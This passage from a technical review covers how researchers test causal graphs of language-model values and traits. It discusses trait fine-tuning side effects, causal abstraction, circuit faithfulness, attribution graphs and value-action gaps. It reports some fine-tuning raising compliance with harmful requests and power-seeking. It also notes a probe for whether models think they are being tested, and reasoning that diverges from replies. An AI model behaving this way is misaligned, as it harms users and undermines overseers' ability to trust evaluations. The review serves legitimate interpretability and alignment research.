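If the effect runs only one way, L is 0. If both directions work entirely through one shared disposition, L is 1. If A and B affect each other directly, and nothing else is involved, L is the product of the two direct effects.

For the Power and Achievement prompts in the experiment on GPT-4o, L is (0.49 × 0.18) / (0.55 × 0.19) = 0.84. With feedback, repeated trips round the loop would make each push about six times as large, since 1/(1 − 0.84) ≈ 6. It seems more likely that both prompts simply make the model more ambitious, although feedback is possible.

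L is negative for opposite-signed pairs, so one shared disposition can't explain them, but two, such as elaboration and caution, can. Suppose steering thoroughness adds 1 point of elaboration, while steering disclosure adds 1 point of caution and removes 0.3 points of elaboration. Suppose also that thoroughness rises by 1 for each point of elaboration, and disclosure rises by 0.5 for each point of elaboration and by 1 for each point of caution. Steering thoroughness then raises disclosure by 0.5, while steering disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.3. Each direction moves its own behaviour as intended, and neither behaviour affects the other.

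We can't tell from the matrix alone which explanation is right, because directions that push on enough things at once can produce any matrix. In Ong and colleagues' data, such directions are the more likely explanation for many same-signed pairs, given the strong shared pattern. Feedback remains a serious possibility for the opposite-signed pairs. Pooling different kinds of prompts may also contribute, since it can create cycles that don't exist in any single setting.

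Better interventions could decide the matter. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets*, studied linear graphs that may contain both cycles and hidden common causes. They prove that experiments determine every direct effect if, for each ordered pair of variables, at least one experiment sets the first and leaves the second free. (The proof excludes loops whose effects add up to exactly 1.)

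Measuring every effect directly takes few experiments if researchers can set several variables at once. Eight experiments are enough for 67 behaviours. There are 70 ways to choose four experiments out of eight, so each behaviour can be set in a different group of four. No group of four contains another, so for any two behaviours, some experiment sets the first but not the second. Six experiments would be enough for 17 values.

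But the experimenter must fix each chosen variable and cut it off from its usual causes, which nobody can yet do with a model's behaviours. A more practical test is to steer the same behaviour with different tools. If A affects B, B should respond to a given change in A the same way whichever tool produced the change.

### Four ways to bring out a trait

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* comes close to this test. The researchers chose 24 traits, such as narcissism, cooperation, risk affinity and self-preservation, and brought out each one in up to four ways:

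- a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward

The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, which left 240 runs. The researchers excluded 24 of these because they did not change the intended trait. GPT-5.6-luna scored the answers on every trait from 0 to 100. The researchers then stretched the ends of the scale, so that a change from 95 to 99 counts for more than one from 50 to 54, and divided the resulting scores by each trait's usual spread. In a typical run, the average side effect was about a quarter as large as the effect on the intended trait.

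The researchers tried several ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured effects.

| Forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other models on the same data | 0.71 |
| System prompts in the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning in the same model | 0.42 |
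| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best instructions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| Symmetry | 0.18 |

If the effects were normally distributed around zero, correlations of 0.71, 0.58 and 0.42 would mean predicting the right sign in roughly 76, 70 and 64 per cent of cases.

The forecast in the third row ignores the trait being trained. For the effect of cooperation on narcissism, for example, it is the average change in narcissism from fine-tuning on all the other traits. Yet it predicts as well as prompting the model to be cooperative, so much of what fine-tuning does doesn't depend on the trait in the training data. The researchers call this drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model show less care for the user, claim sentience more often and refuse fewer harmful requests. Across the 24 traits, it correlated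 at 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version, so fine-tuning may partly undo the model's training as an assistant.

Drift probably also explains part of the agreement between models, and the training data may explain some of it. All three models learned from the same 50 answers per trait, mostly written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers removed questions whose answers clearly expressed other traits, but they acknowledge that natural text never expresses just one trait. If the cooperative answers are also deferential, training on them may make every model more deferential, whether or not cooperation itself has that effect.

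### Why the other forecasts did worse

The symmetry forecast assumes that A changes B as much as B changes A. It scored only 0.18 for fine-tuning but 0.56 for reinforcement learning. Even for the same models and traits, a graph drawn from the reinforcement learning runs would therefore contain many two-way links, while one drawn from fine-tuning would be much more one-way.

Some effects were much stronger in one direction than the other. Fine-tuning towards honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning towards narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Fine-tuning towards spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, while fine-tuning towards power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. The researchers describe spitefulness as "downstream" of the other dark traits, but in a causal graph based on these numbers, the arrows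 would run from spitefulness to the others. Drift can also produce this pattern. If fine-tuning on almost anything raises one trait and doesn't change another, the effects between those two will look one-way even if neither affects the other.

Human psychology helped somewhat in predicting the effects. The researchers matched the models' traits to human ones and had Claude Opus 5.5 turn published correlations between the human traits into forecasts. These forecasts correlated at 0.32 with the measured effects, rising to 0.41 for the pairs most strongly related in people. But fine-tuning on cooperation had roughly the opposite effect to the one forecast. It made the models less agreeable, less caring towards the user, more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Human correlations also have no direction, so they can't predict one-way effects.

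Claude Opus 5.5 also forecast the results from the test descriptions alone. The researchers tried ten sets of instructions, most based on a particular theory of how training generalises. Telling Claude to use its intuition worked about as well as the best theory, with a correlation of about 0.35.

The models' predictions of their own side effects were worse, at 0.24. The researchers asked each model whether training it on one trait would increase, decrease or not change another. The models were right about the direction in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for Claude. They seem to have no useful inside knowledge of their side effects, or at least none that they can report when asked.

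### What one kind of intervention says about another

Prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each make a model "more cooperative", but they may do it in different ways, just as different drugs can produce the same total cholesterol in different ways. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* raises the same problem for the effect of starting breastfeeding on babies' weight, because some mothers continue for longer than others. An estimate of this effect carries over to another group of mothers only if such differences don't affect the weight.

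For language models, the differences between interventions do matter. The side effects of system prompts correlated at 0.83 between models, but at only 0.58 with those of fine-tuning and 0.52 with those of reinforcement learning. The effects of example answers in the prompt predicted those of fine-tuning fairly well in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.67) but hardly at all in the assistant version (0.16). A graph found with prompts is therefore best treated as a first guess about the effects of training, and a graph found with fine-tuning is an even weaker guide to those of reinforcement learning.

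Even two methods of activation steering can disagree. Abootorabi and colleagues steered models towards each of 20 values and measured how often they picked answers expressing each of the others. They then subtracted the average of each row and column, because some directions have strong effects in general and some values are easy to move. If an effect is 0.6, its row average 0.3, its column average 0.4 and the overall average 0.2, the part specific to that pair is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.1.

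The remaining effects tended to follow Schwartz's circle, raising neighbouring values and lowering opposed ones, when the directions were computed from differences in activations. This pattern almost disappeared when the directions were tuned to produce the desired answers, although these directions moved the target value about as well. Two researchers could therefore steer the same value in the same model about equally well and draw different causal graphs.

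How far a trait spreads to new topics may be easier to predict. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models to show a trait in one kind of conversation and measured how often it appeared in others. The relationship between the rates was often close to a straight line across model families, once they were converted to a scale on which 50 per cent is 0 and 84 per cent is 1. This helps predict whether a model trained to be cautious about medicine will also be cautious about finance, but not whether caution changes its honesty.

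To find arrows that hold across methods of intervention, researchers can test the same pair with several methods. Suppose that, after subtracting the effects of neutral prompts and neutral fine-tuning on B, a prompt raises A by 1 point and B by 0.5, while fine-tuning raises A by 2 points and B by 1. B rises half as much as A both times, which supports an arrow from A to B. If reinforcement learning then raises A by 1.5 points and lowers B by 0.3, at least one of the methods is probably also changing something besides A, or the methods are changing different parts of A. A researcher could still use the arrow to forecast the effects of prompts and fine-tuning, but should label it with those two methods.

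## Testing a graph against the model's internal computation

The tests described so far all score a model's answers. That is enough to test a graph of the model's behaviour, but not a graph of its internal computation, because different computations can produce the same answers. For example, Claude adds numbers correctly without using the schoolbook method it describes. To test a graph of the computation, researchers change a state inside the network and check whether the result matches the graph's prediction.

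### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction defines when a small graph correctly describes a large network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets it out with two maps. The state map τ translates the network's activations into values of the graph's variables. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it might translate a certain pattern of activations into "state = Texas". The intervention map ω translates an intervention on the graph, such as setting the state to California, into a change of activations. The graph is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i,

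τ(network run on x under ω(i)) = graph run on x under i.

In words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the graph.

Researchers usually also require each variable to have its own, non-overlapping part of the network. This makes the graph a constructive abstraction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

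### An interchange intervention, step by step

The usual test is the interchange intervention, which copies a state from one run into another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a tiny network that computes "a and b". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b,

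and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. It gets all four inputs right:

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The proposed graph has two inner variables. V₁ copies a, V₂ copies b, and the output is true if both are true. In the network, h₁ is supposed to represent V₁, and h₂ to represent V₂. One swap tests this as follows:

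1. Run the network on a base input, (false, true), which gives h₂ = 0.50.
2. Run it on a source input, (true, false), which gives h₁ = 0.45.
3. Copy the source's h₁ into the base run and finish the calculation. The result is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false".
4. Make the same swap in the graph. V₁ is now true, from the source, and V₂ is true, from the base, so the graph predicts "true". The two disagree.

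Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the graph agree. Four inputs form 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping each of two variables in every pair gives 32 swaps. The network and the graph disagree on six of them, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent.

The graph predicts "true" after only eight of the 32 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75 per cent. The network tested here gets only two of those eight right, and in both the base and the source are (true, true), so the copying changes nothing. All six real swaps that should give "true" fail. Researchers should compare the score with that of always giving the most common answer, or report it separately for each predicted output.

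The failures reveal a real error in the graph. Each hidden unit also takes 0.05 from the other input, and the network needs those contributions to reach 1 for (true, true). Without them, the total would be 0.95.

A language model has far too many possible inputs to try every pair, so researchers test a sample of pairs. They also have to locate each variable in the model, because nobody designed its units to represent anything in particular.

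### Maps that can match anything

A variable is often spread over many neurons. To swap it, researchers convert the activations to new coordinates, replace one coordinate with its value from the source run, and convert back. Suppose the sum of two neurons represents a variable. In the base run the neurons are 3 and 1, so their sum is 4 and their difference is 2. If their sum in the source run is 10, the swap sets the sum to 10 and keeps the difference at 2, which makes the neurons 6 and 4.

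The standard method, distributed alignment search, finds these coordinates through training, which adjusts them until the swaps produce the outputs that the graph predicts. Because training selects a map that passes the test, a high score may be due to the map rather than the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network. They make five assumptions:

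- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The argument relies mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because a layer's state still contains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the algorithm's variable from that state even if the network never calculates it. After the swap, the map can convert the result into whichever state produces the desired output.

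Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice, using a common test task in which a model completes sentences such as "Ann and Bill were in the kitchen. Bill gave the cup to". The algorithm records the order of the names in its one inner variable and uses it to pick the right name. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. In a model with 410 million parameters, accuracy with the most powerful map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

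Nonlinear maps also make it harder to tell where a network represents a variable. In a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and checks whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at the earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, that difference disappeared.

### Several explanations for one network

Many explanations can pass the tests even without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "a but not b" and for "b but not a", and then see whether either holds.

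The network was small enough for the researchers to enumerate the possible explanations. They found 85 parts of it that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the units in each part could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways that fitted the activations, which gave 45,543 readings in all. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements within the network.

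Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity either.

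These networks are tiny, and nobody can enumerate the explanations of a large language model. Méloux and colleagues also examined a somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks needs to show why.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the graph. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Someone who wants to forecast the side effects of steering can accept several graphs as long as they give the same forecasts. If two graphs predict different results for an intervention, the researcher can perform it and reject at least one of the graphs. But someone who claims to have found how a model computes its answer also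 has to rule out other graphs that make the same predictions.

### Restricting the maps and testing on new inputs

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and was near perfect only at the end of training, as expected if the test measures what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this interpretation but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

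Restricting the maps to linear ones makes sense only if models represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default, but a low score may mean that the model represents the variable nonlinearly. The paper treats the choice of maps as part of a wider question about which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

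Testing on new inputs is a stronger safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low. The map had learned something about the training names rather than a general variable for their order. A random split of the sentences would not have revealed this, because the same names would have appeared in both sets. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) also finds that the inputs used to learn an abstraction affect how well it generalises.

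Another useful check is to train the same kind of map on a copy of the model with random weights. If the map scores 95 per cent on the trained model and 94 per cent on the random copy, it can reach nearly all of that accuracy without anything the model learned in training. If its score on the random copy is no better than always giving the most common answer, the 95 per cent is much stronger evidence about the trained model.

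Researchers can also train a network to fit the graph. Geiger and colleagues treat each failed swap as a training example. In their tiny network, a single update to the weights made all 32 swaps agree, and the network still computed "a and b" correctly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with labelled concepts built in from the start. The annotation system uses more than 33,000 concepts, and the resulting model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These methods could produce models that are easier to describe with a graph, but they don't test whether a graph of an existing model is right.

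### How the choice of swaps affects the score

An accuracy score is an average over the swaps the researcher chose. Asiaee shows how much this choice can matter, using a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Asiaee made smaller versions of the network with only 256 units in one layer, which has 512 in the original. Each smaller network stands in for the graph, as a simplified model of the original. In each test, Asiaee uses two images for the base and source runs, swaps each of the 256 units with probability p, and makes matching swaps in the original. The score is how often the two networks then name the same digit.

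| How the layer was reduced | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Keeping random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A test swaps about 26 units at p = 0.1 and about 128 at p = 0.5. The network with merged units scores 0.984 in the milder test but does poorly in the more severe one. The 0.984 is less impressive than it seems, because a network that keeps 256 units at random scores 0.954 in the same test. With only a tenth of the units swapped, both networks probably still name the digit in the base image most of the time.

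The severe test isn't necessarily better, because mixing the states of two images may create a combination that no real image produces. The failed swap in the tiny network did this too, since no input gives both h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.50. Researchers should choose swaps that resemble the interventions they want to use the graph for, and report the score for several strengths.

Certified Interventional Fidelity, the method that gives Asiaee's paper its title, accounts for the uncertainty in such scores. A standard 95 per cent interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred runs and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be misled. Asiaee therefore spreads the permitted 5 per cent error probability over all possible stopping points, allowing 0.05 × 6/(π²n²) after n runs, which adds up to 0.05 over every n. Hoeffding's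 bound, which is used to set a safe sample size, gives a margin of ±0.019 after 5,000 runs, and this correction widens it to ±0.046.

A second version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true score, it simulates a gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The interval excludes every value for which the gambler has reached 20 times the stake. In the mild test, the second version needed 342 runs to certify that the network with merged units scores at least 0.95, while the first version needed 9,849.

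Both versions remain valid no matter how often the researcher checks the results. Asiaee also describes how to focus on swaps that seem likely to fail and then reweight them so that the final score still refers to the original mix of swaps. As Asiaee acknowledges, these methods don't show that the graph has the right variables or that the score measures the right thing.

### Circuit scores

A circuit is a set of components and connections inside a network that is thought to perform a particular task. To test one, researchers usually ablate everything outside it, replacing the activations there with zeros, averages, or activations from another prompt. They then measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. For example, if the full model's output score is 3.0 points higher for the right name than for the wrong one, and the gap is 2.61 points with the circuit alone, the circuit scores 87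 per cent.

This is the score originally reported for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, on the same kind of name-completion task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit with other ablation methods that seemed equally reasonable. Its score could rise above 100 per cent or fall below zero, depending on details such as whether they cut single connections or whole components.

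Different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues describe a small network, compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the words. Replacing its activations with zeros destroys that information, so the connection must be part of the circuit, but replacing them with activations from another prompt leaves the positions the same, so the connection isn't needed. Neither answer is wrong, so the researcher has to decide whether tracking positions is part of the task.

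*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* also undermines the popular shortcut of judging a new circuit by its overlap with one already accepted as correct, because the accepted circuit may itself depend on the ablation used to find it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) likewise argues for measuring what a circuit does as well as its overlap.

Later work has tried to combine different interventions. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains why one kind may not be enough. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, removing just one changes nothing, so this test misses both. Restoring just one in a run where both are corrupted brings the answer back, which reveals that component. If the answer needs both components, removing either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one doesn't help. The paper's method uses both tests to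 distinguish these two cases from each other and from a third, in which the components' contributions add together.

Asiaee put intervals around scores for circuits in GPT-2 Small on this task. Five circuits, with between 3 and 13 attention heads (components that move information between words), restored 96 to 97 per cent of the original behaviour. Certifying a score of at least 90 per cent took only 110 runs, even for the smallest circuit. But the score cuts off values below 0 or above 100 per cent, so it would hide extreme results like those Miller and colleagues found. The scores are also so close together that this test hardly distinguishes a circuit with three heads from one with 13.

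There is still no agreed standard for testing a graph against a model's internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), proposes an evaluation framework with five dimensions and lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

### Attribution graphs and replacement models

An attribution graph traces how a model arrives at one output. Its nodes are mostly features with recognisable meanings, such as "Texas", and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method for language models. A model's own neurons rarely have such clear meanings, so the researchers trace a replacement model instead. In the replacement model, a cross-layer transcoder replaces the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that transform the activations at each layer. The transcoder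 is a separate network trained to reproduce those blocks' outputs using only a few active features at a time.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply a similar method to an image generator and describe the steps:

1. Run the original model once and record its activations.
2. Replace each multilayer perceptron with its transcoder, and add the transcoder's error on this input as a constant.
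3. Fix the attention pattern, which determines how much information passes between positions, and the scaling of the activations at their recorded values.
4. Calculate the edges. With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and the original input. A feature with an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3 to the next feature contributes 0.6.
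5. Remove the features and edges with the least influence.

Before the last step, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, because the added error terms correct for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. This match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. A better test is to measure how much of the computation runs through the error terms, which have no interpretation.

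*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, gives figures for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explained about 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the outputs they were trained to imitate. The graphs had a completeness of 0.95, which means that 95 per cent of the direct contributions to their nodes, weighted by importance, did not come from error terms. The replacement score was lower, at 0.8, because it counts only influence that avoids error terms along the whole path from input to output. For example, if 95 per cent of the influence avoids error terms at each step, 81 per cent (0.95⁴) avoids them over four steps.

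These figures measure how well the replacement model covers the computation, not whether the original model computes its answer in the same way. To check that, researchers have to change something inside the original model and compare the effect with the graph's prediction. Anthropic's researchers did this when they replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

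Mazur and colleagues did this for their image generator by strengthening or weakening features from the graph while it produced an image. A transcoder computed only the block containing the feature, and the rest of the original model ran unchanged. In ten of their experiments, annotators compared images with and without the intervention, without knowing which was which. In one experiment, they tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and it ruined the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. This comparison shows that the graph adds something to simpler ways of choosing features. The colour result held in another version of the generator, and a different generator showed an effect in the same direction, although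 an AI model did all the rating in both of these tests.

### The objection to explaining a substitute

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), the philosophers Šekrst and Geld argue that an attribution graph explains the replacement model, and explains the original only if the replacement is faithful. Researchers call a replacement faithful when its outputs match the original's. But two mechanisms can have the same outputs and work differently inside, so a readable feature in the replacement may correspond to nothing in the original. Šekrst and Geld compare this use of replacement models to studying one organism and drawing conclusions about another because the two are similar.

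They accept that perturbing the original model weakens the objection. Claude itself answered "Sacramento", and the replacement's predictions would probably have failed if it had misrepresented Claude's computation. But they think some of the problem remains, because the feature the researchers changed still came from the transcoder.

A successful swap of the "Texas" feature is evidence that some internal state of the model carries information about Texas and affects the answer. It doesn't show that the rest of the graph is correct, since other graphs could predict the same answer. Researchers can rule out some of these graphs by also checking intermediate steps. If the graph has a path from "Texas" through a second feature to "Austin", then suppressing "Texas" should weaken the second feature by the predicted amount, and restoring the second feature should bring "Austin" back.

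Šekrst and Geld mainly criticize a newer method that describes activations in English, but one of their points also applies to graphs. Researchers used the method to detect whether a model thinks it is being tested. When they made prompts more realistic, the measure moved in the expected direction. But it would have moved the same way if the underlying state represented how artificial a prompt looks. An intervention can therefore confirm that a state matters without showing that its label is correct.

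### What a test of a value graph would need

To test Kang and colleagues' graphs against the model's computation, researchers would first have to replace the questionnaire scores with internal states. A value score is an average over many separate prompts, but an interchange intervention needs variables that exist within a single run. A model answering a question about Empathy has no Achievement score, but it might have an internal state that reflects its disposition towards Achievement, and researchers would have to use that state as the variable.

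The search for these states could start with steering directions or the value neurons that Su and colleagues altered. Each value needs its own part of the activations, which may be hard to achieve when directions overlap as much as Pan and colleagues found. The states must also arise in the order the graph implies, so if an arrow runs from Understanding to Empathy, the state for Understanding must arise earlier in the computation. The graph also needs a number on each arrow, because the arrows alone aren't enough to predict what should happen after a swap.

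A test could then go as follows:

1. Use one set of roles and questions to find the states, allowing only linear maps.
2. Ask the model a new question in two new roles, one as the base and the other as the source.
3. Copy only the state for Understanding from the source run into the base run, and let the model finish its answer.
4. Compare the changes in the other states, and in the answer, with the graph's predictions.

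Suppose Understanding is 0.1 in the base run and 0.7 in the source run, and each point of Understanding raises Empathy by 0.5 in the graph. The swap should then raise Empathy by 0.3. If Religious isn't a successor of Understanding, it should stay the same. The source role may also have raised Empathy directly, for example because it describes a nurse, but this doesn't affect the test because the swap doesn't copy the state for Empathy. This is the main advantage over steering with the role itself, which changes many values at once.

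Running the same test on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the agreement comes from the maps. Shuffling the names of the values on the graph would show whether its particular arrows matter. The researchers should also swap several values at a time, since a graph might predict single swaps well and fail when half of the 17 values change. They should report results separately for swaps that the graph predicts will have an effect. In a graph with few arrows, most predictions are "no change", and those would be correct for any model that hardly responds to swaps.

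The researchers also need to check the labels separately, because a state labelled "Understanding" might represent an agreeable tone and could still raise Empathy by 0.3. They could test this with texts that show understanding in a blunt tone and texts that have an agreeable tone but show no understanding.

If the predictions fail, either the graph is wrong or the researchers have looked for its variables in the wrong place. Finding states that pass the test on new roles and questions would settle the question in the graph's favour, but a failed search can't prove that no such states exist. A graph that fails this test may still predict the side effects of steering, because it can describe the model's behaviour without each value having its own location in the network.

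## Checking that value scores predict behaviour

Value graphs predict questionnaire scores, but someone who steers a deployed model usually cares more about what it will do, such as whether it advises a user to lend their savings to a friend. To predict this, the graph needs another arrow, from a value to a behaviour. Questionnaire scores alone can't support that arrow, even if they support the arrows between values well, because they don't measure behaviour.

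If a disposition towards Security produces both a model's answers about security and its cautious advice about money, the score predicts the advice, and steering the disposition changes both the answers and the advice. But the model may have learned to answer questions about security separately from how to advise people about money. Steering could then change the answers without changing the advice.

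### Stated values and chosen actions

Psychologists use the term "value-action gap" for the difference between what people say they value and what they do. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) measured it in seven language models, using 56 of Schwartz's values and 132 scenarios, each combining one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work or health. They asked each model how far it agreed with a value in a scenario. Separately, they had it choose between two actions, one favouring the value and one going against it. They used eight wordings for each task, averaged the answers, and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree".

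The stated value and the action conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. The study's main measure, the F1 score for "disagree", ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores look much worse than the conflict rates, but the models agreed with most values, and F1 tends to be low when the answer it measures is rare. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

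GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below that because its actions hardly varied. In 1,385 of the 1,421 cases where its action conflicted with its stated value, it had disagreed with the value but chose the action that favoured it. This count and its F1 score imply that it chose the action opposing the value in only about 3 per cent of all cases. By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini's actions matched its stated values in about 85 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent expected by chance, so its stated values predict its choices, but only moderately well.

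The test itself may have caused some of the conflicts. A language model wrote the actions, and annotators judged 88 per cent of the 90 they checked to be correct. Other conflicts look reasonable. One model agreed with loyalty in American religious life but, as plenty of loyal people would, it chose to publicly criticise fellow believers it disagreed with instead of supporting them in every instance.

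Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They gave ten models Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on Reddit posts asking for advice, where each option expressed a different value. Across the ten values, questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.32 with how often the models chose the matching options. The correlation for 47 human volunteers was 0.41.

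This correlation may reflect the options more than the models. All ten models chose the values in almost the same proportions, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between any two models. The human average also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average, although individual people differed widely. The proportions could mostly depend on which options are good advice, since an option that expresses Power probably suits few family disputes. Because the models hardly differ in their choices, the data can't show whether a model with a higher Power score chooses Power more often.

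### Whether explicit reasoning closes the gap

Choosing between two or four options is still close to answering a questionnaire. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models write their own replies to 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, they asked the model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. They then had it write one reply directly and, in a separate task, another after four steps of written reasoning. A judge built from two OpenAI models identified the values in each reply and whether the reply encouraged them. Its agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 between two humans.

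The table shows how well the replies matched the stated values in 500 of the scenarios. The measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage".

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

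Every model did better than random labels. Reasoning slightly lowered the match between values and behaviour in three models and slightly raised it in Gemini, so it didn't close the gap. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning that a model appears to reason from principles without acting on them.

The size of the gap is harder to judge. A reply that leaves a value out counts as neutral, so if a model's stated position is to encourage six values but its short reply mentions only three, that counts as three mismatches. Macro-F1 can also be low when most labels match. Suppose GPT-4o's stated position is to encourage Benevolence in 98 of 100 scenarios and stay neutral in two, while its replies encourage it in 90, including those two. The labels match in 88 scenarios, but F1 is 0.94 for "encourage" and zero for the other two labels, so the average is only 0.31. This might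 be why Benevolence scored close to the random baseline even though GPT-4o endorsed it so often.

The distance between stated and expressed values suggests a smaller mismatch. For GPT-4o's direct replies, it was 0.1685 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about 3.4 of the ten values being off by one step, such as from "encourage" to "neutral".

GPT-4o often mentioned Stimulation, Power and Achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of the reply, but it was more likely to keep Security and Universalism. When the researchers tried to repair these mismatches, correcting the reasoning before the model wrote its reply raised the match only from 0.432 to 0.444, while rewriting a direct reply raised it from 0.451 to 0.577. The same kind of judge guided the rewriting and scored the result, which favours rewriting. But people in blind comparisons also preferred the repaired versions, by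 a larger margin when the researchers had rewritten the reply. Correcting the reasoning should have helped more if values affected replies mainly through the written reasoning.

### Questionnaires and realistic requests

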